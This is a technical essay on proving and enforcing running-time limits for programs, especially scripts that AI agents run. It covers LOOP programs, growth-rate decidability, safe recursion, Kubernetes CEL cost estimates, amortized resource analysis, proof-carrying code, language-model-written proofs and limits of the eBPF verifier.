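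Finite automata can repeat instructions. An automaton that reads its input once from left to right takes *n* steps. If its head can also move backwards, it may loop forever, but with *q* states and *n* + 2 head positions (one for each symbol and one at each end), it has only *q*(*n* + 2) combinations of state and position, and it cannot repeat one if it halts. An automaton with 50 states that halts on a file of 40,000 symbols therefore takes at most about two million steps. But finite automata are as limited as the one-tape machines that run faster than *n* log *n*, so they cannot find duplicates among entries whose length is unlimited.

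### Loops with a fixed number of passes

In 1967, Meyer and Ritchie's *The complexity of loop programs* studied a much more powerful language whose programs still always halt. Its variables hold non-negative whole numbers of any size. A program can set a variable to zero, add one to it, copy it to another variable, or repeat a block of instructions with `LOOP X`. The value of X on entry fixes the number of repetitions, even if the block changes X. Python's `for i in range(x)` works the same way.

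A guarantee of halting does not make a program fast, as this example shows:

```
LOOP N
  LOOP X
    X = X + 1
  END
END
```

The inner loop adds one to X as many times as X's value on entry, so it doubles X. If X starts at 1, the doublings take 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on additions, for a total of 2ⁿ − 1 when N is *n*. For *n* = 100, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ additions, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion per second. A certificate that this program halts within 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be correct but useless to an operator.

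Meyer and Ritchie showed how to compute a bound on a program's running time from its length and how deeply its loops are nested. They use a series of functions, each of which applies the previous one *x* times, starting from 1. The first is 2*x*, the second is 2ˣ, and the third is a tower of *x* twos, each the exponent of the one below. For a program of *k* instructions with loops nested *d* deep, the bound is the *d*th function applied *k* times to the largest input, *x*. If no loop contains another, *d* is 1 and the bound is 2ᵏ*x*, which is linear in *x*. The doubling program has five instructions and a depth of two, so its bound is 2^(2^(2^(2^(2^*x*)))), although it takes fewer than 2ˣ steps.

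A checker can improve on this bound in special cases. For example, a loop never runs if the program has just set its counter to zero. But Meyer and Ritchie proved that for every depth of three or more, no algorithm can always tell whether a program of that depth runs within one of the bounds for the next lower depth. Adapting Viola's construction shows why. For any machine H, we write a LOOP program that simulates H for X steps, which takes loops nested two deep. The program then sets Y to X if H has halted and to zero otherwise, and computes a tower of Y twos, which takes loops nested three deep. Computing the tower is always quick if H never halts, but takes an enormous time on all large inputs if H halts.

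LOOP programs compute the primitive recursive functions, which include addition, multiplication, the *x*th prime number and almost every other function that programmers need. Meyer and Ritchie did not expect their bounds to be useful in practice for such a powerful language. They remark that a program whose best bound is the seventh function in the series might as well contain an infinite loop.

### Programs whose growth rate a checker can compute

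In 2008, Amir Ben-Amram, Neil Jones and Lars Kristiansen found a weaker language in which a checker can decide whether some polynomial bounds a program's running time. Ben-Amram and Hamilton (2019), in *Tight Polynomial Worst-Case Bounds for Loop Programs*, showed how to find such a polynomial.

Programs in this core language can copy, add and multiply non-negative whole numbers. The command `loop E { ... }` repeats a block E times or fewer, with E again fixed on entry. Instead of if-statements, the language has `choose`, which runs either of two commands. It has no subtraction, constants or tests. A program therefore cannot make its next action depend on whether H halted, so the construction with H fails.

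To analyse an ordinary program, a checker first translates it into the core language. It replaces every if-statement with a `choose` and works out a maximum number of passes for each loop. The result covers every possible choice, including those the original program makes.

Suppose a script reads every entry in a file once a day and then adds a batch of new entries. In the core language, with Work counting the entries it has read, the script becomes:

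```
loop Days {
  Work := Work + Size;
  Size := Size + Batch
}
```

The analysis first uses the 2008 method, which takes polynomial time, to find any variables that grow faster than every polynomial. There are none here, but Size would be one if the loop contained `Size := Size + Size`. Let *w*, *s* and *b* be the starting values of Work, Size and Batch, and let *t* be the number of passes. The algorithm ignores constant factors, so it writes 2*s* as *s*.

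| Stage | Work | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One pass | *w* + *s* | *s* + *b* |
| 2. Two or more passes, without constant factors | *w* + *s* + *b* | *s* + *b* |
| 3. With the number of passes | *w* + *ts* + *tb* | *s* + *tb* |
| 4. Stage 3 applied twice | *w* + *ts* + *t*²*b* | *s* + *tb* |

At stage 2, the algorithm combines the formulas with themselves until nothing changes. After two passes, Work is *w* + 2*s* + *b*. The algorithm drops the coefficient 2, leaving *w* + *s* + *b*, and a third pass adds no new terms. At stage 3, it multiplies by *t* the terms that the loop adds again on each pass. (If the loop overwrote a variable on the first pass, the variable's starting value would not get this factor, because the loop could add that value only once.) At stage 4, the algorithm combines the new formulas with themselves. Work now includes *t* times the new Size, which adds the term *t*²*b*.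 The algorithm drops *tb* because *t*²*b* is at least as large. Further rounds change nothing, so the algorithm replaces *t* with Days and reports that Work grows like *w* + Days × *s* + Days² × *b*.

For a file of 10,000 entries, a batch of 1,000 and 365 days, with Work starting at zero, the formula gives about 137 million. The script reads about 70 million entries. If it read the whole file three times a day, it would read 210 million, but the formula would be the same. An operator therefore cannot use the formula as a fixed limit without knowing the constant factor. Ben-Amram and Hamilton note that their method could also produce explicit constants, which they left out to keep the algorithm simple.

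Their bounds are tight, meaning that for every formula in the result, some choices in the core program reach it up to a constant factor. If the bound is higher than the programmer wanted, the analysis can also provide a pattern of execution that leads to it. But the original script may not be able to follow that pattern. Suppose the script reads the whole file on the first day and only the new batch on every later day, for a total of 374,000 entries in a year. The translation replaces the test for the first day with a free choice, so the analysis must allow for reading the whole file every day. A checker could therefore reject this script even though its bound for the core program is tight.

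*Flowchart Programs, Regular Expressions, and Decidability of Polynomial Growth-Rate* (2014) extends the yes-or-no analysis to programs that jump between instructions, if the limits on their loops are known. *Tight Polynomial Bounds for Loop Programs in Polynomial Space* (2020) shows that a polynomial amount of memory is enough to find the tight bounds, although finding them can still take exponential time.

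### Small additions that make the question undecidable again

The core language depends on loops being able to stop early. Meyer and Ritchie's loops always run the full number of times, which makes subtraction possible in a language that can only copy and add one:

```
A = 0
LOOP X
  X = A
  A = A + 1
END
```

If X starts at 5, it then takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and ends at 4, so the program has subtracted one. If the loop could stop early, X might end at any value from 0 to 5. With reliable subtraction, a program can test whether a number is zero and use such tests to simulate an arbitrary machine step by step.

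In 2012, Ben-Amram and Kristiansen proved that polynomial growth becomes undecidable when loops run exactly the stated number of times, even in a very small language. It stays undecidable if an assignment may store any smaller number instead of the intended one, but becomes decidable again if assignments can never reduce a variable.

*On Decidable Growth-Rate Properties of Imperative Programs* (2010) adds instructions that reset a variable to zero to the core language with early exits. A checker can still always tell polynomial growth from faster growth, but the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, whereas without resets it takes polynomial time. The paper shows how a reset can limit growth by comparing two almost identical loops, which both begin each pass by setting X3 to X1 + X2. The first loop then copies X3 into either X1 or X2. If it alternates and both variables start at 1, they grow to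 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, and one of them exceeds two million after 30 passes. The second loop instead either copies X3 into X1 or sets X2 to zero. X2 can then never grow, so with the same starting values X1 is at most 31 after 30 passes.

### Safe recursion

In 1992, Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook designed a language that contains only polynomial-time programs but can express every polynomial-time function. Its programs are recursive definitions, which compute the result for a string from the result for that string without its last digit.

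Each function has two kinds of input, normal and safe, separated by a semicolon, so *f*(*x*; *y*) has a normal input *x* and a safe input *y*. Only a normal input can control a recursion, which works through that input's digits one at a time. The program can only do simple things with a safe input, such as add a digit, remove one, or check the last one. The result of an earlier stage of a recursion may go only into a safe position, and a value that depends on a safe input may never go into a normal one.

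For example, append(*x*; *y*) adds the digits of *x* to the end of *y*, one at each step of a recursion on *x*. We can use it to write repeat(*n*, *x*;), which starts with an empty string and appends *x* to the previous result once for each digit of *n*. The rules allow this because the previous result goes into the safe position of append. If *n* has 30 digits and *x* has 100, the output has 3,000 digits.

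Suppose we instead start with a single digit and append the previous result to itself once for each digit of *n*. After 30 stages, the output would have more than a billion digits. The rules forbid this definition because it puts the previous result in both positions of append, including the normal one.

The output of a safe recursive function is never longer than its longest safe input plus some polynomial in the lengths of its normal inputs. Each stage of a recursion can therefore add only a polynomial number of digits to the previous result, so the result's length cannot keep doubling. The number of stages is at most the length of a normal input, so the total length and the running time both stay polynomial.

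To express an arbitrary polynomial-time function, we take a machine that computes it within, say, *n*³ steps. Three nested recursions on the input provide enough stages to run the machine one step per stage. Because the machine's configuration changes at each stage, we keep it in a safe position. The recursions serve as the clock described in the previous section.

A checker only has to confirm that each value is in a permitted position. The checkers of Hainry, Kapron and colleagues apply a similar idea to ordinary loops by preventing growing data from controlling them. *A Programming Language for Feasible Solutions* (2025) presents CorePolyC, a language with assignments and loops whose programs also run in polynomial time. Its soundness proof bounds running time by showing that if programs can only produce outputs of polynomial length, they also run in polynomial time.

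### What a restricted language costs

Safe recursion can express every polynomial-time function, but it excludes some polynomial-time algorithms. The natural recursive version of insertion sort sorts all but one of the entries, then goes through the sorted list to find where to insert the remaining one. The sorted list is the result of an earlier stage of the recursion, so it cannot control another recursion, and a checker rejects the program even though it takes only about *n*² steps. Some other safe recursive program sorts the same lists, but the general way to obtain it is to simulate a machine inside nested recursions, which few programmers would want to write or read.

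A language whose programs always halt cannot express some useful programs, including its own interpreter. Suppose a LOOP program could take the text of any LOOP program and an input, and compute the result. We could then write a LOOP program that uses this interpreter to run any given program on that program's own text and adds one to the result. Given its own text, the new program would have to output one more than its own output, which is impossible.

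A restricted program can also be enormously longer than an equivalent general one. Blum proved in 1967 that for every computable function *f*, there is a general program of some length *s* whose shortest LOOP equivalent is longer than *f*(*s*).

For example, a few pages of Python can search for a LOOP program P that has more than 10¹⁰⁰ instructions and no shorter equivalent, then run P on the input the script was given. Such programs exist because LOOP programs compute infinitely many functions, and only finitely many of those have short programs. The script rules out each shorter program by finding an input on which its output differs from P's. It works on many candidates for P in rotation, so it doesn't get stuck on one that does have a shorter equivalent. Every LOOP program halts, so each comparison finishes and the search eventually succeeds. The script then computes the same function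 as P, so every LOOP program equivalent to the script has more than 10¹⁰⁰ instructions.

The same argument works for safe recursion and for clocked programs. In a clocked program, much of the extra length can be in the number that sets the clock, which has to allow for the time the search takes. The theorem doesn't establish how much longer everyday programs become, since nobody needs the function in this example. For an agent's scripts, having to rewrite programs like insertion sort probably matters more.

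### Cost limits in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, a system for running software on large groups of machines, uses a restricted language in this way. Its API server receives the configuration of everything that runs on those machines. Users can define new types of configuration objects and attach validation rules written in the Common Expression Language (CEL). The rules run inside the API server, so a rule that takes too long could slow down the whole system.

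According to the Kubernetes documentation, a CEL program is a single expression, and the language is not Turing-complete. It has no general loops, but operations such as `all` and `exists` go through the items of a list. CEL measures work in cost units, which don't depend on the hardware or how busy it is. A simple comparison uses 1 unit, and writing out a list uses at least 40. Matching a text against a search pattern takes roughly as many units as the length of the pattern times the length of the text.

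When a user submits a rule, the API server estimates how much computation it could need in the worst case and refuses the rule if the estimate is too high. The estimate depends on the maximum sizes the user declares for lists and texts. In an example from the Kubernetes reference pages, a rule requires every text in a list to contain a certain phrase. Without declared sizes, the server refuses the rule because the estimate is more than 100 times the budget. If the user declares at most 25 texts of at most 10 characters each, the server accepts the same rule.

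A rule can pass without declared sizes if its running time grows slowly enough with the size of the data. The server accepts a rule that compares every number in a list with 5, but rejects one that makes the same comparison for every number in a list of lists. A rule usually exceeds the limit only if it takes time proportional to *n*² or worse on data of unlimited size (Kubernetes, 2022).

The server also counts cost units while a rule runs and stops the rule if it uses too many. In the source code of June 2025, Kubernetes (2025) limits one evaluation of an expression to 1 million units, or roughly 0.1 seconds, and all the rules for one object together to 10 million units, or roughly one second. Kubernetes sets a higher limit on the estimate for each expression, 10 million units in version 0.29.6 of a related library, so a rule can pass the first check and still exceed the runtime limit.

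For example, a rule that forbids duplicates in a customer list can compare every entry with every entry. A list of up to 40,000 entries could require 1.6 billion comparisons, which is far above the limit on the estimate. A list of up to 1,000 entries could require a million. If each comparison takes five units, including the work around it, the estimate is 5 million units and the server accepts the rule, but it would stop the rule partway through a full list. To be sure that the rule finishes, the user has to declare a smaller maximum, such as 400 entries, which reduces the worst case to 800,000 units.

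The estimates can also be too high. Red Hat describes a bug in which the estimator ignored the declared maximum length of fields that can hold either a number or text. It treated their length as unlimited, so users could not use rules on these fields until developers fixed the estimator.

Some checks can't be written in CEL. Kubernetes' *KEP-2876* (2021), the design document for these rules, gives as examples checks on data nested to an arbitrary depth and checks that have to contact another system. To contact another system, users still have to run a separate program, which the API server calls over the network. The server can stop waiting for that program after a set time, but it cannot estimate from the program's text how much computation it will use.

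## Proving a bound for one program and checking the proof

A third approach is to accept a program only if it comes with a valid proof that it stays within its budget. This doesn't require adding a clock to the program or restricting what programmers can write. The checker is sound because it never accepts a program without a valid proof. It is not complete, because some true bounds have no proof, as with the machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, and because people may fail to find a proof that does exist.

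Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. The recursive insertion sort from the previous section sorts the first *n* − 1 entries, then inserts the last one using at most *n* − 1 comparisons. Its worst-case number of comparisons therefore satisfies T(*n*) = T(*n* − 1) + (*n* − 1), with T(1) = 0. An equation like this, which gives the count for one size in terms of smaller sizes, is called a recurrence.

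A person or a tool has to find a formula that solves the recurrence. Wherever the formula came from, the checker only has to substitute it into the equation. For *n*(*n* − 1)/2, it confirms that (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 + (*n* − 1) equals *n*(*n* − 1)/2. It rejects 10*n* because the substitution fails for every *n* above 11.

### Bounding loops

For loops, the usual evidence is a ranking function. This is a whole-number quantity that is positive whenever the loop starts another pass and falls by at least one on each pass. The loop can then make no more passes than the quantity's starting value. The customer script, written with two `while` loops, looks like this:

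```
i = 0
while i < n:
    j = i + 1
    while j < n:
        compare(i, j)
        j = j + 1
    i = i + 1
```

The outer loop has the ranking function *n* − i, which starts at *n*, so the loop makes at most *n* passes. The inner loop has the ranking function *n* − j, which starts at *n* − i − 1. Summing *n* − i − 1 over every value of i gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. A tool checks a ranking function by examining one pass with arbitrary values of the variables, so the work does not grow with the number of passes.

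A tool can find ranking functions automatically by assuming a simple form, such as *a*·*i* + *b*·*n* + *c*, and searching for suitable numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. For the outer loop, these are −1, 1 and 0. The search fails if no function of the assumed form works, even if the loop always ends quickly.

A valid ranking function can also give a useless bound. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly replaces (*a*, *b*) with (*b*, the remainder of *a* divided by *b*) until *b* is zero. The remainder is always smaller than *b*, so *b* is a ranking function. For numbers below 10¹⁸, this proves only that the loop makes fewer than 10¹⁸ passes. A better proof shows that *b* falls by more than half every two passes, which limits the loop to 120 passes. An operator with a budget of a million steps can accept the program only with the second proof.

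*Selectively-Amortized Resource Bounding*, by Lu, Chang and Trivedi, treats resource bounding as proving that a whole-number "resource variable" never exceeds a given expression. To bound time, we add a counter to the program that increases by one at every step. Proving that the counter never exceeds T(*n*) then proves the time bound. The counter is used only in the proof, so unlike a clock, it does not slow the program down.

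Bounding each loop separately can overestimate the total. Suppose a script reads a file of *n* lines and collects entries in a batch, adding at most one per line. At each marker line, it removes the entries from the batch one at a time. A single marker can cause almost *n* removals, and there can be almost *n* markers, so multiplying the two gives a bound of about *n*² removals. But the script can remove each added entry only once, so it makes at most *n* removals in total. For a file of 40,000 lines, the limit is 40,000 removals rather than 1.6 billion.

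### Potential

Amortized analysis, which Robert Tarjan described in 1985, avoids this overestimate by spreading the resource use of heavy operations over the whole run. It assigns a number called the potential to each state of the program. *Typable Fragments of Polynomial Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis* (2020) explains that if the potential is never negative and each step's resource use is at most the drop in potential during that step, then the total resource use is at most the starting potential.

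For the batch script, the potential can be defined as twice the number of unread lines plus the number of entries in the batch. Reading an entry lowers the first part by two and raises the second by one, so the potential falls by one. Removing an entry also lowers it by one. The potential starts at 2*n* and can't go below zero, so the script takes at most 2*n* steps, however the markers are distributed.

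A ranking function can serve as a simple potential. *Bounded Expectations* (2017) gives the example of a loop that moves *x* towards *y*. The potential is the length of the interval between them, and each pass uses one unit of it.

In Tarjan's method, a person has to invent the potential function. Martin Hofmann and Steffen Jost automated this step in 2003 for the memory use of functional programs, which are built from functions instead of commands that change variables. *Two decades of automatic amortized resource analysis* (Hoffmann and Jost, 2022) surveys the method and its later extensions to time and other resources. The main idea is to consider only potential functions of a simple form. In the original version, every element of a list carries the same number of units, so the analysis only has to find that number.

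### Joining three lists

The survey's main example is a function that joins two lists:

```
append([], y)    = y
append(h : t, y) = h : append(t, y)
```

Here `h : t` is a list with first element `h` and remaining elements `t`. The function copies the elements of the first list in front of the second, which it reuses unchanged. If copying each element takes one step, joining *x* and *y* takes |*x*| steps, where |*x*| is the length of *x*.

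The analysis gives each element of *x*, of *y* and of the result an unknown number of units. When the function takes an element off *x*, that element's units become available. Copying the element uses one of them, and the copy must get from the rest as many units as every other element of the result has. So each element of *x* needs at least one unit more than each element of the result. When *x* is empty, the function returns *y*, so each element of *y* needs at least as many units as each element of the result.

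The expression (x ++ y) ++ z joins *x* and *y*, then joins the result to *z*. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the units on each element of *x*, *y* and *z*, let *m* be the units on each element of the intermediate list, and let *f* be the units on each element of the final list.

| Source of the condition | Conditions | Smallest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Final list | *f* ≥ 0 | *f* = 0 |
| Joining the intermediate list and *z* | *m* ≥ 1 + *f*, *c* ≥ *f* | *m* = 1, *c* = 0 |
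| Joining *x* and *y* | *a* ≥ 1 + *m*, *b* ≥ *m* | *a* = 2, *b* = 1 |

The starting potential is therefore 2|*x*| + |*y*|. This is exactly the number of entries copied, because the first join copies *x* and the second copies both *x* and *y*. Writing x ++ (y ++ z) instead produces the same list but copies only |*x*| + |*y*| entries. With 40,000 entries in *x* and 1,000 in *y*, the first version copies 81,000 entries and the second 41,000.

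All the conditions are linear inequalities, so finding the smallest solution is a linear program, for which fast solvers exist. The two calls to `append` need different numbers of units, so the analysis copies the function's conditions for each call. Hoffmann and Jost note that this copying can make the linear program grow exponentially with the depth of the function calls, but that it causes few problems in practice.

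If a program uses the same list twice, the analysis has to divide the list's units between the two uses. Otherwise, it could count the same unit twice and report a bound that is too low.

### Polynomial bounds and programs the analysis rejects

A fixed number of units per element can give only linear bounds in the length of a list. Later versions also put units on pairs of elements, triples and so on. For the customer script, one unit for each pair of entries is enough. When the script takes the first entry off a list of *n* entries, comparing it with the others uses up the *n* − 1 units on the pairs that contain it. The units on the remaining pairs stay with the rest of the list. The bound is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, with no unknown constant factor.

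*Efficient Cost Bounds with Linear Maps* (2025) explains why the analysis uses binomial coefficients, which count the ways to choose *k* elements from *n*, instead of powers such as *n*². Removing one element changes these coefficients according to a linear rule, Pascal's identity, so the analysis can still use a linear program even though the bound is not linear.

The form of the potential limits the bounds that the analysis can find. Merge sort's comparisons grow as *n* log *n*, which is not a polynomial and grows faster than every linear function, so the best possible polynomial bound is quadratic. One unit per pair is again enough, because splitting a list into parts of *k* and *n* − *k* entries releases *k*(*n* − *k*) units, at least as many as the *n* − 1 comparisons that merging the parts can take. For 40,000 entries, this proves a limit of almost 800 million comparisons, but merge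 sort needs at most 574,465. A checker with a budget of a million comparisons would reject merge sort on this evidence, even though the program stays within the budget. According to Hoffmann and Jost, researchers have recently proposed versions of the analysis with logarithmic potential.

In many languages, functions can store data for later use. If a stored list kept its potential, each call could spend the same units again. The simplest remedy is to forbid stored data from carrying potential. The analysis therefore works much better on functions that receive all their inputs at once than on equivalent functions that receive them one at a time, which must store the earlier inputs.

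*Automated Resource Analysis with Coq Proof Objects*, a 2017 paper by Carbonneaux, Hoffmann and colleagues, reports that their tool, Pastis, performed about as well as the best existing tools of its kind in experiments. If Pastis cannot find a bound, a user can add information and try again without rewriting the program.

### Certificates that travel with the code

If proofs are easy to check, the person who runs a program does not have to find the proof or trust whoever did. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, used this idea to let users add their own code to an operating system's kernel, where a faulty program could damage the whole system. Their method, proof-carrying code, works as follows:

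1. The kernel's developers publish a safety policy, which is a set of rules that all added code must obey.
2. The programmer supplies machine code together with a formal proof that the code obeys the policy.
3. The kernel works out from the code and the policy exactly what the proof has to show, and checks that the proof shows it.
4. If the check succeeds, the kernel runs the code without monitoring it for violations of the policy.

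This method needs no signature or trusted third party. If an attacker changes the code in transit, the kernel checks the proof against the changed code. The proof then fails unless it shows that the changed code obeys the policy, in which case the code is safe to run. In tests with small programs that filter network traffic, checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The main practical difficulty was producing the proofs.

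Necula and Lee returned to proof-carrying code in 1998 with *Safe, Untrusted Agents Using Proof-Carrying Code*, which includes limits on resource use among the policies that a proof can cover. The agents in the title are mobile agents, programs that travel to another computer and act there for their owner. The receiving computer has to run code it can't trust, as does a server that runs an AI agent's scripts.

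Most systems for certifying code left out running time. *Resource Bound Certification* (Crary and Weirich, 2000) covers it with a type system, a set of rules that a compiler uses to check how a program combines its values and functions. A function's type includes a limit on its running time, which can depend on the function's arguments. The compiler automatically produces executable programs with certificates. Crary and Weirich describe their type system as decidable, so the checker always finishes, but it must reject some programs that would have stayed within their limits.

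The Mobile Resource Guarantees project later applied proof-carrying code to resource limits. Aspinall et al. emphasise that checking a certificate remains a simple computation, however complex the methods the producer used to build it. The certificate gives a formula that grows with the input, but a device has a fixed amount of memory or time, so the recipient still has to relate the two. Aspinall and MacKenzie's *Mobile Resource Guarantees and Policies* therefore uses two policies. The guaranteed policy is a proved bound that depends on the input's size, while the target policy gives a fixed limit and a range of permitted inputs.

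For the three lists, the guaranteed policy would be 2|*x*| + |*y*| units. If the target policy allows 100,000 units when *x* has at most 40,000 entries and *y* at most 1,000, the worst case is 81,000 units and the program passes. If *x* may have 50,000 entries, the worst case is 101,000 units and the program fails. This step is simple arithmetic, so each recipient can use the same certificate with a different limit.

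A bug in an analysis tool could make it report a bound that is too low. Pastis guards against this by writing a proof of each bound for Coq, a general proof checker now called Rocq. If Pastis makes a mistake, Coq rejects the proof, so users do not have to trust Pastis.

### What still has to be trusted

Someone still has to trust the proof checker, but this is much less risky than trusting every proof, because a checker can be a short program that engineers examine once and use for millions of proofs. A person also has to read the proved statement and confirm that its bound is within the operator's limit, since a proof that a program stops within 10⁹ steps doesn't show that it stops within 10⁶.

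The cost model is harder to get right. Hoffmann and Jost point out that the proof of soundness works for any choice of costs, so someone has to verify separately that the chosen costs match reality. For example, when Python runs `if entry in seen` and `seen` is a list, it may compare `entry` with every item in the list. A cost model that counts this line as one step would certify a linear bound for a script that takes time proportional to *n*². To turn steps into processor time, an analysis also needs a reliable upper limit on the running time of each piece of machine code. For one simple processor, the Renesas M32C/85, researchers who combined the two kinds of analysis obtained bounds less than 34% above the longest running time they measured.

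Python makes this especially difficult. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, note that the language has no precise written definition. In practice, it is defined by the behavior of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Andrews and Zhang had AI agents translate CPython's functions into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and test each translation against the original. By November 2026, reviewing agents had accepted translations of 4,071 functions, covering 16% of CPython. A proof that an agent's Python script stays within a time limit would need a model like this for every part of Python the script uses, and the model would also have to include how long each operation takes.

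A compiler can also invalidate a bound proved for the source code, because the compiled program may perform extra operations that were not counted in the proof. Even a compiler that has been proved correct may not prevent this, since such proofs usually show that the compiled program produces the same results, not that it takes the same number of steps.

One solution is to prove the bound for a later stage of compilation. Haslbeck and Lammich's *For a Few Dollars More* proves correctness and bounds worst-case resource use for programs in LLVM's intermediate representation, a low-level language that many compilers use before they produce machine code. It proves an *n* log *n* bound for introsort, a fast sorting method that standard libraries use. The method handles this kind of bound, which polynomial potential cannot express, but people had to guide the proof.

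Another solution is to prove properties of the machine code itself. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete run of a Linux program on an x86 processor, the type in most servers and many personal computers. This removes the need to trust the compiler, but it makes the proofs much larger. Even a simple program runs a lot of library code before it reaches its own first line. For example, the library's routine for comparing two texts has 316 instructions and 45 jumps on the x86 processor that Leip's team used, while a simpler library's routine on another type of processor has 14 instructions and four jumps. The proof also assumes a particular processor model and that nothing outside the program interferes with it.

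### Proofs written by language models

Until recently, the effort of writing proofs kept most developers from using these methods. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the correctness proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, take eight times as many lines as the compiler. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that finds many proofs automatically, but programmers still have to supply hints, such as "decreases" clauses (ranking functions) and facts that remain true throughout a loop. Dafny's developers proposed a tool that uses language models to write these hints.

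Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because a proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review the code.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem showed how much easier proofs had become to produce. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the total length. *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs that call functions in the libraries.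 That is an average of about 750,000 lines of proof per test program.

The proofs show that each test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. This guarantee holds in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory. It does not bound running time, because it sets no limit on the number of steps a program can take before it exits.

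*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar project at Google DeepMind. Agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One such property is that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of definitions that people have to trust. Only those definitions need human review. These proofs do not bound running time either.

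The same methods could in principle prove time bounds. The model of the processor would need a counter that rises by one with each instruction, and the proof would have to show that the counter never exceeds T(*n*). This would take more work, because a proof that a loop never writes outside its memory does not have to establish how many passes the loop makes. A proof of a time bound would need a ranking function or a potential for every loop, including those in library code.

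*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), from the verification company Runtime Verification, argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty shifts to deciding what to prove. A checked proof shows only that the program, as modeled, meets its specification, not that the specification describes what people want. This is less of a problem for budgets than for correctness. People can disagree about what counts as a duplicate in "removes duplicates correctly", but "takes at most a billion steps" is unambiguous once the operator has chosen a cost model. The cost model therefore needs the most careful review.

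### Requiring an agent to supply the proof

A harness could require an agent's language model to write a bound and a proof with every script. The operator would choose the limit, the cost model and the proof checker in advance, and the harness would run the script only if the checker accepted the proof. If the checker rejected it, the model could repair the proof or write a simpler script.

Parts of this approach already exist. A researcher at the security company zkSecurity has had Claude Code write RISC-V machine instructions together with Lean proofs that the instructions are correct. The essay *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* proposes proof-carrying code as a way for AI agents to share code safely, since an agent that receives a program could check its proof without trusting the sender.

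The model doesn't have to write the whole proof. For the customer script, it could supply the two ranking functions, *n* − i and *n* − j, and the formula *n*(*n* − 1)/2, and let an automatic verifier fill in the remaining steps. These hints are shorter than the script. Scripts that call large libraries are harder, but someone could prove a bound for each library function once, and every later proof could reuse it. In both cases, the operator has to make sure the model cannot change the cost model or add unproved assumptions, because either would let it "prove" any bound.

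Whether a proof is worth requiring depends on how much harm an interrupted run would do. If a script runs once, using two minutes of server time that costs three cents, and writing the proof takes $2 of tokens, a timeout is the cheaper protection, as long as the script works on a copy of the file. If the same script runs every night for a year and stopping it halfway would leave a payment system in an inconsistent state, spending $2 on a proof is easy to justify.

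The search for a proof also needs a budget, since a model could keep trying forever to prove a bound that is false or has no proof. The harness can limit the number of attempts, and it can limit the size of each proof to keep checking fast. If the model runs out of attempts, the harness can reject the script or run it under a time limit and risk stopping it before it finishes.

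## From counted steps to seconds: kernel extensions and real-time systems

A proof that the customer script makes at most 800 million comparisons does not show that it finishes within the server's two-minute limit. The script could take up to 80 seconds at 100 nanoseconds per comparison, or up to 160 seconds at 200. Two engineering fields have long experience with converting step counts to seconds. Linux kernel developers automatically check small programs before running them inside the operating system. Designers of hard real-time systems, such as airbags and flight controls, must show in advance that their software always meets its deadlines.

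### How the eBPF verifier limits a program

eBPF is a bytecode, a simple instruction format that the Linux kernel translates into machine code. Users write eBPF programs to extend the kernel. They attach a program to an event, such as the arrival of a network packet, and the kernel runs it every time that event occurs. A slow program can delay everything that depends on the event. Before the kernel accepts a program, a checker called the verifier looks for unsafe memory access, for locks that the program fails to release, and for loops that might never end.

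*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the verifier works. It goes through the program one instruction at a time and records which values each register (a slot that holds one number) could contain. Suppose a register holds one byte of a packet, so its value is between 0 and 255. If the program tests whether the value is above 10, the verifier can't tell the result, so it follows one branch with the range 11 to 255 and later returns to follow the other with the range 0 to 10.

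Twenty tests in a row can create about a million paths. The verifier therefore saves its records at certain points in the program. If a later path arrives at the same point with values that an earlier check already covered, the verifier stops following that path.

The verifier rejects a program if checking it requires processing more than a million instructions across all paths. It follows an ordinary loop pass by pass, so a loop with ten instructions and 1,000 passes uses up about 10,000 of the million. If that loop is inside another loop with 1,000 passes, the verifier would have to process about 10 million instructions, so it rejects the program. A modern processor would run the same program in about a hundredth of a second.

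For programs with only ordinary loops, the limit also caps the number of instructions a run can execute. The verifier has to follow every loop to its end, so no run can execute more instructions than the verifier processed. But one of those instructions may call a helper, a kernel routine that does a larger job, such as updating an entry in a table. The verifier counts the call without examining the helper's code. As with Python's `if entry in seen`, one step can do a lot of work, so the number of steps is a poor guide to running time.

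### Verified programs that run for hours

The helper `bpf_loop` takes a number and a function, and calls the function that many times. The loop is in the kernel's own code, so the verifier only has to check that the function is safe to call repeatedly, rather than follow the loop pass by pass. Programmers can then write long loops without reaching the million-instruction limit.

The function may itself call `bpf_loop`. In their 2023 talk *When BPF programs need to die*, Sahu and Williams gave the example of a loop with 1,000 passes, each of which starts a loop that prints a short message 100,000 times. The program prints 100 million messages and takes about two minutes. Another level with 100 passes would extend this to more than three hours. *Enabling BPF Runtime policies for better BPF management* (Sahu and Williams, 2023) reports that only the size of a program's stack, the memory it uses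 for function calls, limits how deeply these loops can nest. With the maximum nesting, their test program passed the verifier and ran for hours.

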